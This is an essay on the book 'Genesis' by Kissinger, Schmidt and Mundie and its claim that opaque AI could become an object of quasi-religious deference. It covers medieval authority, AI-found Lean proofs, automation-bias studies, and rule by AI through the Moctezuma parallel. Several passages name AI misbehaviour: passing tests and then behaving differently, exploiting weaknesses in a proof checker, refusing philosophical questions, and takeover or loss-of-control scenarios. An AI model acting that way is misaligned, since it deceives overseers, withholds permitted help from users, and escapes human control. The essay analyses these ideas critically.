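# "Genesis" by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie on AI as an object of faith and a quasi-divine authority

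## The book and its claim about faith in AI

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* is a book about how AI may change politics, war, work, science and people's view of themselves. It was written by Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Craig Mundie, a former senior executive of Microsoft. Little, Brown published it on 19 November 2024, almost a year after Kissinger died at the age of 100. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Schmidt and Mundie finished the manuscript after his death, at his request. The title page also credits "with Eleanor Runde", and Smith lists her as the editor in a review of the book.

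"Genesis" takes its part headings from the first book of the Bible. Part one, "In the Beginning", has chapters on discovery, the brain and reality. Part two, "The Four Branches", covers politics, security, prosperity and science, and its title recalls the river of Eden, which divides into four branches in some English translations. Part three, "The Tree of Life", has one chapter, on strategy. The chapter subjects are secular, so the headings alone prove little about the authors' views on religion.

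Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword, which also opens the Czech edition (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, *Genesis*, 2025). He tries to tell the authors apart, attributing the hopeful passages, about abundance and a human species living in symbiosis with its machines, to Schmidt and Mundie, and the warnings to Kissinger. On that reading, the claim about faith is Kissinger's, and his earlier essays support this. But Schmidt and Mundie wrote in a memorial note that they had tried to preserve Kissinger's tone of voice, so a sentence that sounds like him may be theirs.

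### Deference, rule and worship

The claim about faith in AI in *Genesis* combines three different predictions: AI will give people better answers than their own, people will be unable to follow how it reached them, and they may come to accept those answers as people in earlier ages accepted revealed truth.

One is deference, meaning that people will accept an AI's answer because the AI gave it, without judging the reasons. The book attributes this to opacity: anyone can read the system's answers, but nobody can trace how it reached them. It warns that opacity could bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* (2024). Ferguson cites the same passage, which ends with the phrase "dark enlightenment", but gives no chapter for it. The passage covers the same subject as chapter 3, "Reality".

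The book also discusses rule by AI. According to the Kirkus review of *Genesis* (2024), it considers a machine that always makes the correct choice, to which citizens and their leaders may resent giving up their free will, while autocrats may take an interest. A chapter on whether AI might conquer humanity opens with the Aztec emperor's reception of the Spanish, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). Both discussions are probably in Chapter 4, "Politics", though neither outlet names the chapter.

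The last is worship, which means treating an AI as sacred or divine. The book offers weaker evidence for this. Ferguson lists six outcomes that the authors foresee from a race to build one supreme intelligence. In most of them, somebody loses or seizes power. For example, humanity loses control amid the competition, or the companies that own AI gain total dominance. In the fifth, AI has its most lasting and pervasive presence in religious structures rather than in states. The arms-race setting suggests that this scenario comes from chapter 5, "Security". It doesn't necessarily involve worship, because a church could rely on AI without its members considering the AI holy. Smith's report that the authors describe fusing humans with machines as merging with the divine is more suggestive. EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* recounts that Kissinger was curious enough about the subject to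 try a prompt about inventing a religion on an early Anthropic model.

One of these predictions can come true without the others. A radiologist who accepts a program's reading of a scan defers to it, but the program does not govern anyone. A benefits office that lets software settle claims has given it a small part of government, and the claimants may detest the result. Someone might pray to a chatbot and ignore its advice about money. So evidence of deference, which is fairly easy to find, does not by itself support the other two predictions.

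The Publishers Weekly reviewer complained that the authors offer "precious little in the way of evidence". That seems right for the claim about faith, or at least its only support is historical comparison. Kissinger had been trying out those comparisons for six years.

### What the Enlightenment meant to Kissinger

The Enlightenment was the European movement of the 17th and 18th centuries that made reason and testing, rather than tradition or revelation, the standard of belief. Kissinger used the word more broadly, for the whole outlook that replaced medieval Christianity in explaining the world to Europeans. He saw history as a series of such outlooks, which his *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) lists as religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. He worried about a society with no such outlook, in which machines understood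 the world but people no longer could.

Much of this draws on Immanuel Kant, a subject of Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard. Two of Kant's ideas are relevant here, and they lead to different conclusions.

In his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant described enlightenment as growing up, which meant having the courage to use one's own understanding instead of relying on guardians. His examples of such reliance include depending on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for decisions about diet. Kant blamed this dependence on laziness and cowardice, which courage can overcome. Kant's reader could in principle have learned what the doctor knew, but Kissinger's problem is harder because it involves reasoning that no human can follow, even with courage.

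Kant's other idea, from the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), is that people never know things as they are in themselves, only as the human mind structures them. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher emphasized this limit in *The Age of AI* (2021). They wrote that it hardly mattered for two centuries, because the human mind offered the only picture of reality available, but that AI was beginning to provide another. Something like revelation could therefore return, since AI gives people a source of truths beyond the reach of their own reason.

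The step from Kant to AI is loose. Kant meant a limit on all possible human experience, and a program that learns from human measurements and texts does not obviously get past it. The book's examples are also less mysterious than its argument needs. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, found moves that no human had thought of, but anyone can see that it won. Researchers at MIT used AI to find halicin, an antibiotic, and at first could not explain exactly why it worked, but a laboratory can test whether it kills bacteria. In both cases people could check the result without knowing the reasoning behind it, whereas a medieval believer could not check a doctrine about the afterlife.

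*Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review of *The Age of AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, raised a different objection. It argued that the book relied on Kant's account of the limits of knowledge but neglected his call for people to think for themselves, and that a Kant who made that call would hardly have welcomed a world of opaque and unaccountable machines.

### From the Incas to Delphi

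Kissinger came to the subject by accident. According to TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, Schmidt persuaded him to attend a lecture on AI in 2016 at the Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of politicians and business leaders. Kissinger's own account fits 2015 better. He wrote in June 2018 that the talk took place three years earlier, before the Go program it described had played the world's best players. That program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

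The talk led to *How the Enlightenment Ends*, which appeared in The Atlantic. In it, Kissinger asked whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". The comparison takes up one sentence and illustrates bewilderment at a stronger and alien intelligence. Kissinger did not claim that the Incas took the Spanish for gods or predict that people would worship AI.

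He gave more attention to the printing press, which he argued had changed modern history more than any other technical advance before AI. Printing let the search for empirical knowledge displace church doctrine, so an age of reason gradually replaced an age of religion. In his view, printing had spread an existing philosophy, whereas AI had arrived before there was a philosophy to guide it.

Kissinger then set out three dangers. AI might misread its instructions and produce unintended results. It might change how people think and what they value, as when Go becomes only a game to win rather than a way to learn. And it might reach its goals without being able to explain how. He imagined asking a driverless car why it had chosen to hit one person rather than another, and suggested that an honest answer might be that the questioner would not understand. The idea of deference comes from this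 last danger. People who treat a mathematical process as if it were thought, and end up "merely accepting the results", risk losing the ability to think that made them human. Kissinger was worried here about the loss of a skill and had not yet raised the question of faith.

Fourteen months later Kissinger returned to the question with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who was then moving from Cornell to MIT. When Kissinger first met Schmidt, he told him that "Google is a threat to civilization as I understand ...", according to the introduction to the three men's conversation *Does Artificial Intelligence Herald a New Era in Human History?* (2021). Their joint essay *The Metamorphosis*, published in The Atlantic in August 2019, is calmer than the one Kissinger wrote alone. They insisted that AI has no intentions or goals of its own and that describing it in human terms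 is a mistake.

They explicitly compared the arrival of AI to the passage from the medieval to the modern period, which they considered the nearest precedent, though not a true one. Medieval people saw the universe as God's creation and everything in it as an expression of divine will. When the unity of the Church broke, Europe needed a new idea to hold its understanding together, and Enlightenment philosophers supplied reason and experiment. The printing press, which was central to the 2018 version, is absent from this one.

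The essay also has the first religious image of AI in this line of writing. It says that AI systems, which struggle to explain their solutions, in some ways resemble the oracle of Delphi, the Greek shrine whose priestess gave answers in the name of Apollo. The essay uses this comparison because Delphi left the interpretation of its "cryptic messages" to human beings. A Greek city that received an obscure answer had to argue about what it meant, and anyone who simply obeyed such an oracle would skip that work of judgment. Its authors did worry that people would become less inquisitive as they entrusted more of the search for knowledge to AI. One remedy they had discussed was to program digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, especially about the bounds of reality. This strange proposal makes sense only if they already expected people to ask machines such questions and believe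 the answers.

In his 2021 interview with TIME, Kissinger said the coming change in how people perceive the world would be at least as great as the slow change from a religious view to a reasoned one, but "This will be faster". Conversational Leadership's *New period of human consciousness* reproduces the passage.

### *The Age of AI* and the choice to defer

The same three authors developed the argument at book length in *The Age of AI*. The book's main addition is the idea that AI is a third way of knowing the world, alongside faith and reason. In their account, people used to treat whatever they could not explain as either a problem that reason would solve later or an aspect of the divine. AI raises another possibility, a form of logic that humans have not achieved and perhaps cannot. They even suggested that the Gnostics, ancient religious thinkers who taught that a truer reality lies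 behind ordinary experience, might become newly relevant.

This comes close to giving AI the place that revelation once had, but the authors did not call it divine. They wrote that AI does not hope, pray or feel, and that all-knowing machines remain science fiction. They described a more ordinary danger, that patterns AI finds in masses of data could become maxims "accepted as orthodoxy" across the big online platforms, and people's capacity for sceptical inquiry would weaken. This could happen without anyone believing that AI is divine, if many people stopped checking its claims.

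Genesis also argued that a society must choose, task by task, whether to confine AI, work with it as a partner, or defer to it. Its example is an emergency in an aircraft or a car, where either the human or the AI copilot has to give way. Deferring to the AI in such a case is a limited and possibly sensible decision, far from surrender. But the book expected such decisions to add up, and it described strong pressure to rely on AI that makes the choice less free than it first appears. Once an AI does a task better than people can, failing to use it may look negligent, and companies will not forgo what their rivals have. Those who refuse AI altogether, whom the book compared to the Amish and the Mennonites, will find their refusal lonelier and perhaps impossible.

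*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a November 2021 essay in The Wall Street Journal, rejected both deferring to AI and resisting it, and called for a middle course in which human values shape the technology. *The Age of AI* suggests a practical way to live with AI's opacity. It points out that human experts often cannot explain what they know either, and that societies cope through examinations, licences and inspections. Societies could treat AI the same way, permitting a system only after its makers had shown by testing that it was reliable. This is probably the best answer in Kissinger's own writings to the later warning about premodern authority. A patient who trusts a licensed surgeon accepts an authority without following its reasons, but few would call that premodern, because other people have checked the surgeon and can take the licence away.

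The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology did not accept this, because a clever enough system could behave well under test and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did with their emissions. The reviewer also claimed that the authors told people to accept an AI's unexplained refusal of credit or a job interview. That seems unfair, since they compared such decisions to something out of Kafka and wrote that explanations give people meaning and purpose. The reviewer's central question was better: would the age of AI be a step beyond the age of reason, or a step back to an age of faith, in which an "AI priesthood" asked the public to accept "Delphic predictions" and treated doubters as heretics?

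Up to 2021, Kissinger and his co-authors had mostly described AI as the next step after faith and reason. ChatGPT appeared a year later, and in February 2023 they wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* that a seemingly all-knowing machine might set off a revival of "mystic religiosity". *Genesis* asks whether AI could take people back, as the reviewer had feared, to a kind of authority that the Enlightenment had taught them to question.

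## Medieval faith and the acceptance of unexplained answers

The fear of a return to premodern authority rests on an argument about reason that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher set out most fully in their 2023 Wall Street Journal essay on ChatGPT. They begin with how science earned trust. Printing let scholars repeat one another's findings, and knowledge then grew "step by step, with each step testable and teachable". A student who doubted a result could retrace the steps, so understanding grew along with knowledge.

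AI systems, the three men wrote, "start at the other end". They take in more text than any person could read and return a finished answer within seconds. Machine learning also makes them opaque, because each system forms its own picture of the world instead of following rules that a person wrote. People therefore come to know more without understanding more. *Genesis* likewise says, in a sentence collected in Goodreads' *Genesis Quotes*, that machine-learning models let people "know new things" but not "understand how the discoveries were made".

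People who cannot retrace the steps but want to keep using the answers have to trust whatever produced them. The 2023 essay argued that ChatGPT invites such trust because its answers sound authoritative and had, at the time, neither an identifiable author nor citations. It predicted that this would strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. The essay also described a test in which ChatGPT, asked for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, gave one real title with the wrong date and made up the rest. Kissinger was well placed to notice the errors, unlike a student writing an essay about him.

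*Genesis* argues that AI's ability to reach new and correct conclusions by nonhuman methods unsettles five centuries of allegiance to the scientific method. It warns that the premodern acceptance of authority might then return and bring a great reversal in human knowledge, the "dark enlightenment" (unrelated to the anti-democratic political movement of that name). Ferguson's foreword presents the passage as a pair of questions, which is milder than a forecast. The Czech edition makes the passage stronger by translating "acceptance" as *uctívání*, which means veneration or worship, whereas the English wording is about deference.

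The last step of the argument is the doubtful one, because people can sometimes check an answer they cannot explain, as with the chess program and the antibiotic.

The 2023 essay also argued that groups have obeyed an authority "whose reasoning is largely inaccessible to its subjects" more recently than the Middle Ages, most dramatically under the 20th-century ideologies of left and right. This seems a poor example, because communist and fascist states constantly explained themselves in schools, newspapers and party courses, and punished people who disputed the explanation. At most, the comparison supports a worry about who will be allowed to contradict an AI, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can follow its reasoning.

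The essay then returned to the idea, from *The Age of AI*, of a third way of knowing beside reason and faith. This fits poorly with the later talk of a return, since a new way of knowing would not take anyone back. The political thinker Roger Berkowitz reconciled the two ideas in *The New Human-Machine World* (2023). He accepted that knowledge was again becoming something humans cannot grasp, but attributed it to an "inhuman and transhuman intelligence" where earlier ages had attributed it to God. On this reading, people are again trusting what they cannot understand, though they are trusting a new source.

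### What medieval people took on trust

Medieval scholars routinely gave reasons for their views. University teaching relied on disputation, a formal debate in which a master had to answer objections. Thomas Aquinas followed the same plan in his 13th-century *Summa Theologiae*. He posed a question, listed objections to the view he favoured, argued for that view and then replied to each objection. He also called argument from human authority the weakest kind. A century earlier, Peter Abelard had collected contradictory statements by Church authorities on 158 questions and left his students to reconcile them.

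In the same passage, though, he called argument from divine revelation the strongest. He thought reason could prove that God exists, but that people could know God is three persons only because God had revealed it. The book's parallel is fair for doctrines of this kind, and for most laypeople, who knew no Latin and could not have followed the scholars' debates. The Church also set limits on those debates, as when the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions in philosophy and theology in 1277.

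Even this comparison is imperfect. Aquinas accepted what he could not prove because he believed that its source could not be mistaken, and nobody has a comparable reason to believe an AI. The three men who had just found that one had made up articles and attributed them to Kissinger had particular reason to doubt it.

The idea that medieval people simply obeyed comes in good part from later writers with a cause to promote. Mittler and Maissen (2015), in *Aus dem Dunkel ins Licht*, point out that the habit of calling antiquity light and the Middle Ages dark goes back to the early Renaissance and carries a value judgment. Jean d'Alembert introduced the French *Encyclopédie* in 1751 by praising Descartes for throwing off the yoke of scholasticism and authority. The historian Dmitri Levitin, in *The Kingdom of Darkness*, calls d'Alembert a "master propagandist" who told the story "in unambiguously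 political terms". Rodney Stark, a sociologist of religion, goes much further and credits Christians with starting the age of reason, according to Vogt, in *How Christians—Not the “Enlightenment”—Launched the Age of Reason*. Vogt's article is Catholic apologetics, and the caricature of the Middle Ages can be rejected without relying on it.

The modern half of the contrast is too simple as well. Most people believe the Earth is billions of years old without being able to date a rock. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that trusting experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself, and that scientists depend on such trust too. He cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it from personal knowledge.

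Still, human experts answer to colleagues who can follow their reasoning, as a licensed surgeon does. If an AI reaches a conclusion that no expert can follow, people can judge it only by the AI's past record and whatever test they can apply to the answer itself. The quality of that test varies enormously by subject.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

The best test comes from mathematics. In the late 2000s the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial wired to on-off switches. The dial shows the probability that a quantum computer answers yes, so it always reads between 0 and 1, and each group of at most *d* switches can add its own amount to the reading. If *v* measures how much the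 reading varies, the conjecture holds that flipping some single switch moves the dial, on average, by at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many switches there are. An ordinary computer can then predict the quantum computer's answer by looking up the most influential switch, then the next, until the rest barely matter, without needing an exponential number of lookups.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system running an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepted it. A Lean proof must spell out every inference, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, regardless of who or what thought of it.

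Soon afterwards, four researchers who had settled a special case in August read the proof and wrote a shorter exposition for experts. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it. Although he was one of the two people who posed the question, he took the answer on trust, relying on the check and his colleagues rather than on the AI's word. He also recalled an attempted human proof that he had blogged about in 2019 and that turned out to be fallacious.

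The case separates how the model came upon its ideas, which may never be known, from the proof it produced, which anyone with the patience can read. The book's argument conflates the two. The origins of human insights are often unclear too. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman remarks that experienced colleagues can seem to have "supernatural abilities" when they see at once what took others months. Others can still check such a colleague's result instead of taking it on trust.

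Friedman nonetheless calls belief in a Lean certificate "basically an appeal to authority", and he is partly right, since most people who rely on Lean have never inspected it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. He also notes that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

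That post concerned a much harder case for anyone who wants to understand a result as well as know that it is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it fills about 17 million lines of Lean. A draft in ordinary mathematical prose runs to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge did not think it fit to publish.

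*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked the proof in four ways within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. The proof has a kind of authority, but a sceptic can download it and try to find an error.

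Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", said Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). Knowledge has grown without understanding, as the 2023 essay predicted. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, see this as a loss. A reader can in principle check a traditional proof alone, without relying on anyone's testimony, and can learn from it the ideas that make the theorem true. A human reader can do neither with seventeen million lines of code. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds a complaint about power, since scientists must now "entrust their research to machines that AI corporations control".

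It is unclear how long the gap will last. Experts have already made sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Other proofs are harder to understand. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released hundreds of proofs in October, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the one in her own field so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians used to be "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is changing this. The image is less gloomy than a dark enlightenment, because astronomers keep asking questions when a telescope shows them something they cannot explain.

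### Advice without a proof checker

Lean can check mathematical proofs because a mathematical question has an exact statement and a proof is a finite list of steps, but medical advice has neither feature. A trial can show that a drug helps 60 patients in 100, but not whether a particular patient would have done better on a different drug. Policy advice is even harder to check, because a government cannot repeat the same decade with a different tax code. People disagree about what counts as a right answer to a moral question, so even a perfect record of outcomes would not settle whether an AI had advised well. Trials, audits, second opinions and open argument still provide some checks, but they are slow and partial, and an individual user can rarely carry them out.

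Recent experiments suggest that many people do not check AI's answers even when they can. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave nearly 1,400 people short reasoning puzzles that tempt hasty readers into wrong answers. Some people worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three studies, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

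*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a smaller trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had taken about 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to judge its output. They worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them got sound recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on diagnostic accuracy and the second about 73%. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

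These results support the prediction of deference but not the book's explanation for it. The participants could have solved the puzzles themselves with a pencil, but many accepted the chatbot's answers anyway. That looks more like the laziness Kant complained about than like a believer's submission to a mystery. Making AI explain itself might therefore help less than the authors hoped, because a person who doesn't check an answer may not check an explanation either.

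The 2023 essay proposed "a sophisticated dialectic" as the remedy, meaning a trained habit of questioning AI's answers. A medieval master of disputation would have recognised this habit. The Pakistani trial suggests that a short course will not be enough to teach it.

### "Techno-theological territory"

A reviewer for the New York Journal of Books thought that *Genesis* "occasionally tips into techno-theological territory" and criticized the "breathless inevitability" with which it describes scientific method giving way to an intelligence that people regard much as they would a god. Publishers Weekly objected that the book neglects AI's known limitations and that its authors have only faith in technological progress to support their belief that machines could become sentient.

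*Genesis* does invite a religious reading of AI. The publisher's description, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies used in its *Book Launch*, presents AI as "testing our relationship with the divine". But the religious comparison in the "dark enlightenment" passage describes a danger to avoid, and elsewhere Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie reject both "blind faith" and "unjustified fear" as a basis for strategy. The New York Journal of Books reviewer also acknowledged that they call present AI "deeply flawed" and warn of "information without explanation".

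Half of the argument in "Genesis" has held up well. In 2024 a machine that delivered important truths no human understood was largely speculation, but by the end of 2026 mathematicians had several such truths. Instead of responding with premodern acceptance, some protested within hours, and others began turning the proofs into something a person can follow, which Aaronson expects to take years for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have the training and the motive to insist on understanding a proof, whereas a patient with a worrying symptom may just want the answer.

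## Moctezuma, the philosopher-king and rule by AI

Chapter 4 of *Genesis*, "Politics", is about giving a machine power over other people, a larger step than taking its word about a symptom. The chapter opens in 1519, when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards. As Michigan Public retells the book's story, the ruling Aztecs seem to have mistaken the newcomers for gods. Their emperor, Moctezuma (or Montezuma), met them, took their advice and became their hostage, and the Spaniards then took over. An anonymous summary of the chapter, survival8's *Politics (Ch.4)* (2026), adds that Cortés used Moctezuma as a proxy ruler.

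Kissinger's 2018 line about the Incas conveyed only bewilderment, but this story shows how a ruler can gradually lose power. A ruler in awe of strangers asks for their advice. It seems good, so he keeps asking until he cannot manage without it. By then the advisers rule in practice, though he never decided to surrender. A modern government might start by asking an AI for economic forecasts, then let it draft the budget, and end up with ministers signing papers they no longer know how to question.

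### What happened in Tenochtitlan

Historians have challenged much of the Aztec story. In *Burying the White Gods*, Camilla Townsend (2003) argues that there is little evidence that the Aztecs ever seriously believed the Spaniards were gods. One of the first people to claim in print that they did was Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, who was writing in 1552 and had never been to the Americas. Cortés's letters are the only surviving documents that an eyewitness certainly wrote during the conquest, and he never claimed in them that anyone took him for a god.

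In the best-known version, the Aztecs expected the god Quetzalcoatl to return from the east in the year that Cortés arrived. Townsend, relying partly on Susan Gillespie's study of the 16th-century texts, finds no trace of this prophecy from before the conquest. Its parts came together only in the 1560s, in the Florentine Codex, a history that young Aztec noblemen helped a Spanish friar compile. These noblemen had a motive to believe the prophecy, because it made it easier to explain why their fathers and grandfathers, the priests and nobles of the time, had failed to foresee the invasion.

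The Aztecs did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend thinks the word also covered demons, sorcerers and people who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. She cites a story that the conquistador Bernal Díaz told as a joke. When some local allies wanted help against their enemies, Cortés sent Heredia, a lame musketeer with one blind eye and a badly scarred face, to pose as a *teotl*. The trick makes much more sense if the allies wanted a frightening sorcerer than if they expected a glorious god.

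Moctezuma's behaviour does not look like awe either. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, sent painters to record the number of men, horses and boats, and apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed as they marched inland. By the time they approached Tenochtitlan, his capital, he knew that they won battles on open ground. He let them in because his subject peoples would probably rebel if he fought them there and failed to win quickly. He also seems not to have wanted their advice. Díaz recalled that Moctezuma had heard reports of the Spaniards' sermon so often that he asked them not to give it again.

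Matthew Restall, a historian at Pennsylvania State University, goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). He told Publishers Weekly in an interview (*Questioning the Conquest*, 2017) that he had found that many supposed facts about the meeting, at which Moctezuma is said to have surrendered, "were invented or propagated 500 years ago". According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Restall argues that the Spaniards submitted to Moctezuma. They spent 235 days in the city as his guests, under escort, and no letter or minute that they wrote there survives. That is odd, because they were rebelling against their own governor and would need written records if they ever stood trial.

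Cortés claimed that he seized Moctezuma about a week after reaching the city in November 1519. Townsend thinks April 1520 is more likely, when a second Spanish army landed with orders to arrest Cortés and he had nothing left to lose. If she is right, Moctezuma went on governing for about five months with the Spaniards as his guests.

The reviewer does not accept all of this. Several soldiers, including some who testified against Cortés in 1526, recalled that Moctezuma had accepted some kind of allegiance to the Spanish king and spoken of prophecies. Restall's book leaves that evidence out. Townsend allows that Cortés may have based the speech on something Moctezuma said, but she thinks it was courtly politeness and doubts that Moctezuma gave up his kingdom.

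If Townsend and Restall are right, there was little awe or consultation, so the parallel loses its first two steps. It was the Spaniards who depended on the Aztecs, for every meal, and Cortés ended Moctezuma's rule by taking him prisoner. Awadh in northern India might be a better example of the slide the book describes. Its ruler promised in an 1801 treaty to follow the East India Company's advice, and the Company annexed the state in 1856.

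What remains of the Aztec case is a less tidy and perhaps more worrying precedent for AI. An experienced ruler let a dangerous party into his capital because the alternatives looked worse, then lost control when circumstances changed in a way he could not prevent. He did not have to be credulous to make this mistake, so a government of sceptics could make it too.

Moctezuma's enemies also played a part in the conquest. Restall told Kirkus Reviews that about 200 native soldiers fought the Aztecs for every Spaniard who did. Cities such as Tlaxcala used the newcomers to defeat an old rival and then came under Spanish rule. Townsend gives more weight to technology, and argues that these allies stayed because they could see Spanish ships bringing more horses and weapons. The two accounts are largely compatible, and both describe something closer to states racing to use AI against one another than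 to a people bowing to it. But the Spaniards came with aims of their own, to serve a king and make a fortune, and the Aztecs' experience cannot show whether an AI would have any.

### Plato's ruler and Schmidt's constitution

The chapter's second parallel is the philosopher-king, Plato's ideal ruler, whose right to rule rests on superior wisdom rather than consent. In the *Republic*, Plato compared a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. He argued that someone who has studied it should steer, whatever the crew thinks. According to the summary, Aristotle objected that no single person could know enough, so citizens should share power. An AI that combined the knowledge of a whole civilization might overcome that objection. The summary also mentions a milder arrangement, in which the AI, as the philosopher, advises elected leaders, who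 still make the decisions.

Aristotle had another argument, which a ruler cannot answer just by knowing more. He wrote in the *Politics* that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and that the guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Citizens have to live with a policy, so their verdict counts even if they could not have designed it. A defender of rule by AI might reply that the machine could predict their verdict, but it has long been dangerous for a government to claim to know what people want without asking them.

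Plato might have rejected an opaque AI. He expected his rulers to be able to explain what goodness is, and he compared people who hold true opinions without understanding to blind people who happen to take the right road. Citizens who followed a reliable machine without knowing its reasons would also lack understanding, even if the machine had it.

In the interview that Michigan Public carried, Schmidt said AI should eventually follow reasoning better than people do, so he proposed a thought experiment in which an AI is given a constitution and allowed to govern. The first difficulty is who would write the constitution. This question already arises on a small scale, because Anthropic has written and published what it calls a constitution to guide its Claude models. Anthropic can revise it without a vote, which may be acceptable for a product but would not be for a state.

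Schmidt's second difficulty is that human societies live by compromise and tolerate some mistakes and deviance. If a perfect computer told everyone what to do, "the people would revolt". The summary says they might revolt against a policy that serves humanity's long-term welfare but harms people alive today. Schmidt concluded that he prefers democracy.

Public opinion may be less hostile than he expects. Some people have told pollsters that they would give seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Saying so did not commit them to anything, and some may only have been expressing their opinion of their politicians. Even so, their answers suggest that rule by AI does not repel everyone.

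The prediction of revolt also does not fit well with the story of Moctezuma, because a revolt protects people only if it comes while they can still win. The Aztecs revolted and drove the Spaniards out of the city in June 1520, but fourteen months later they had lost it for good.

### The machine as mediator

"Genesis" warns about this kind of surrender in chapter 4, but chapter 5, "Security", argues for trusting AI with some of the gravest decisions governments face. In the passages that EDRM quotes, the book expects several superior intelligences rather than one supreme AI. These could act as counterweights to one another and might keep the peace between states better than humans can. The book admits that giving AI this responsibility early is a risk, but argues that relying on perfect human performance may be riskier. It also argues that in diplomacy and defence, only AI can manage some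 of the dangers that AI creates.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie also expect people to accept AI's authority. Just as a couple in a bitter divorce can see that they need a mediator, nations may accept a machine's impartiality as "necessarily superior to the self-interestedness of a human". A version of the argument appeared in Foreign Affairs as *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024).

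This has a reasonable basis, since drones and cyberattacks may move too fast for a person to respond. *The Age of AI* had already allowed for deferring to a machine in an emergency. But an AI that maintains a balance of power would be closer to a judge than to a divorce mediator, who cannot impose terms because either spouse can reject them and go to court. The essay describes hypothetical machines that avoid war by making immediate, carefully divided transfers of territory, to which the people living there might object.

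A machine without self-interest may still be partial, because someone has to train it and choose its goals. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask who had trained an American AI mediator. The essay also warns against trusting a machine merely because it has no passions. It points out that a chess program might play on to the last pawn if nobody had told it the rules for ending the game, and raises the question of what would make an AI that feels no pain show restraint in war.

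Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie recognized some of the danger. They wrote that if AI solved problems that people should have solved themselves, some people might find it hard to admit "that we have come to cede too much power to machines". Others might lose all confidence in human abilities, and be crushed to learn that a peaceful solution had existed all along and no person had thought of it.

In its closing pages, *Genesis* calls on people to avoid "a passive future", but it is hard to see how they could while machines kept the peace for them. The argument for accepting the risk is also uncomfortably close to Moctezuma's reasoning as Townsend reconstructs it. Moctezuma knew that the Spaniards were dangerous but judged that keeping them out was more dangerous.

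### Dignity and conscious choice

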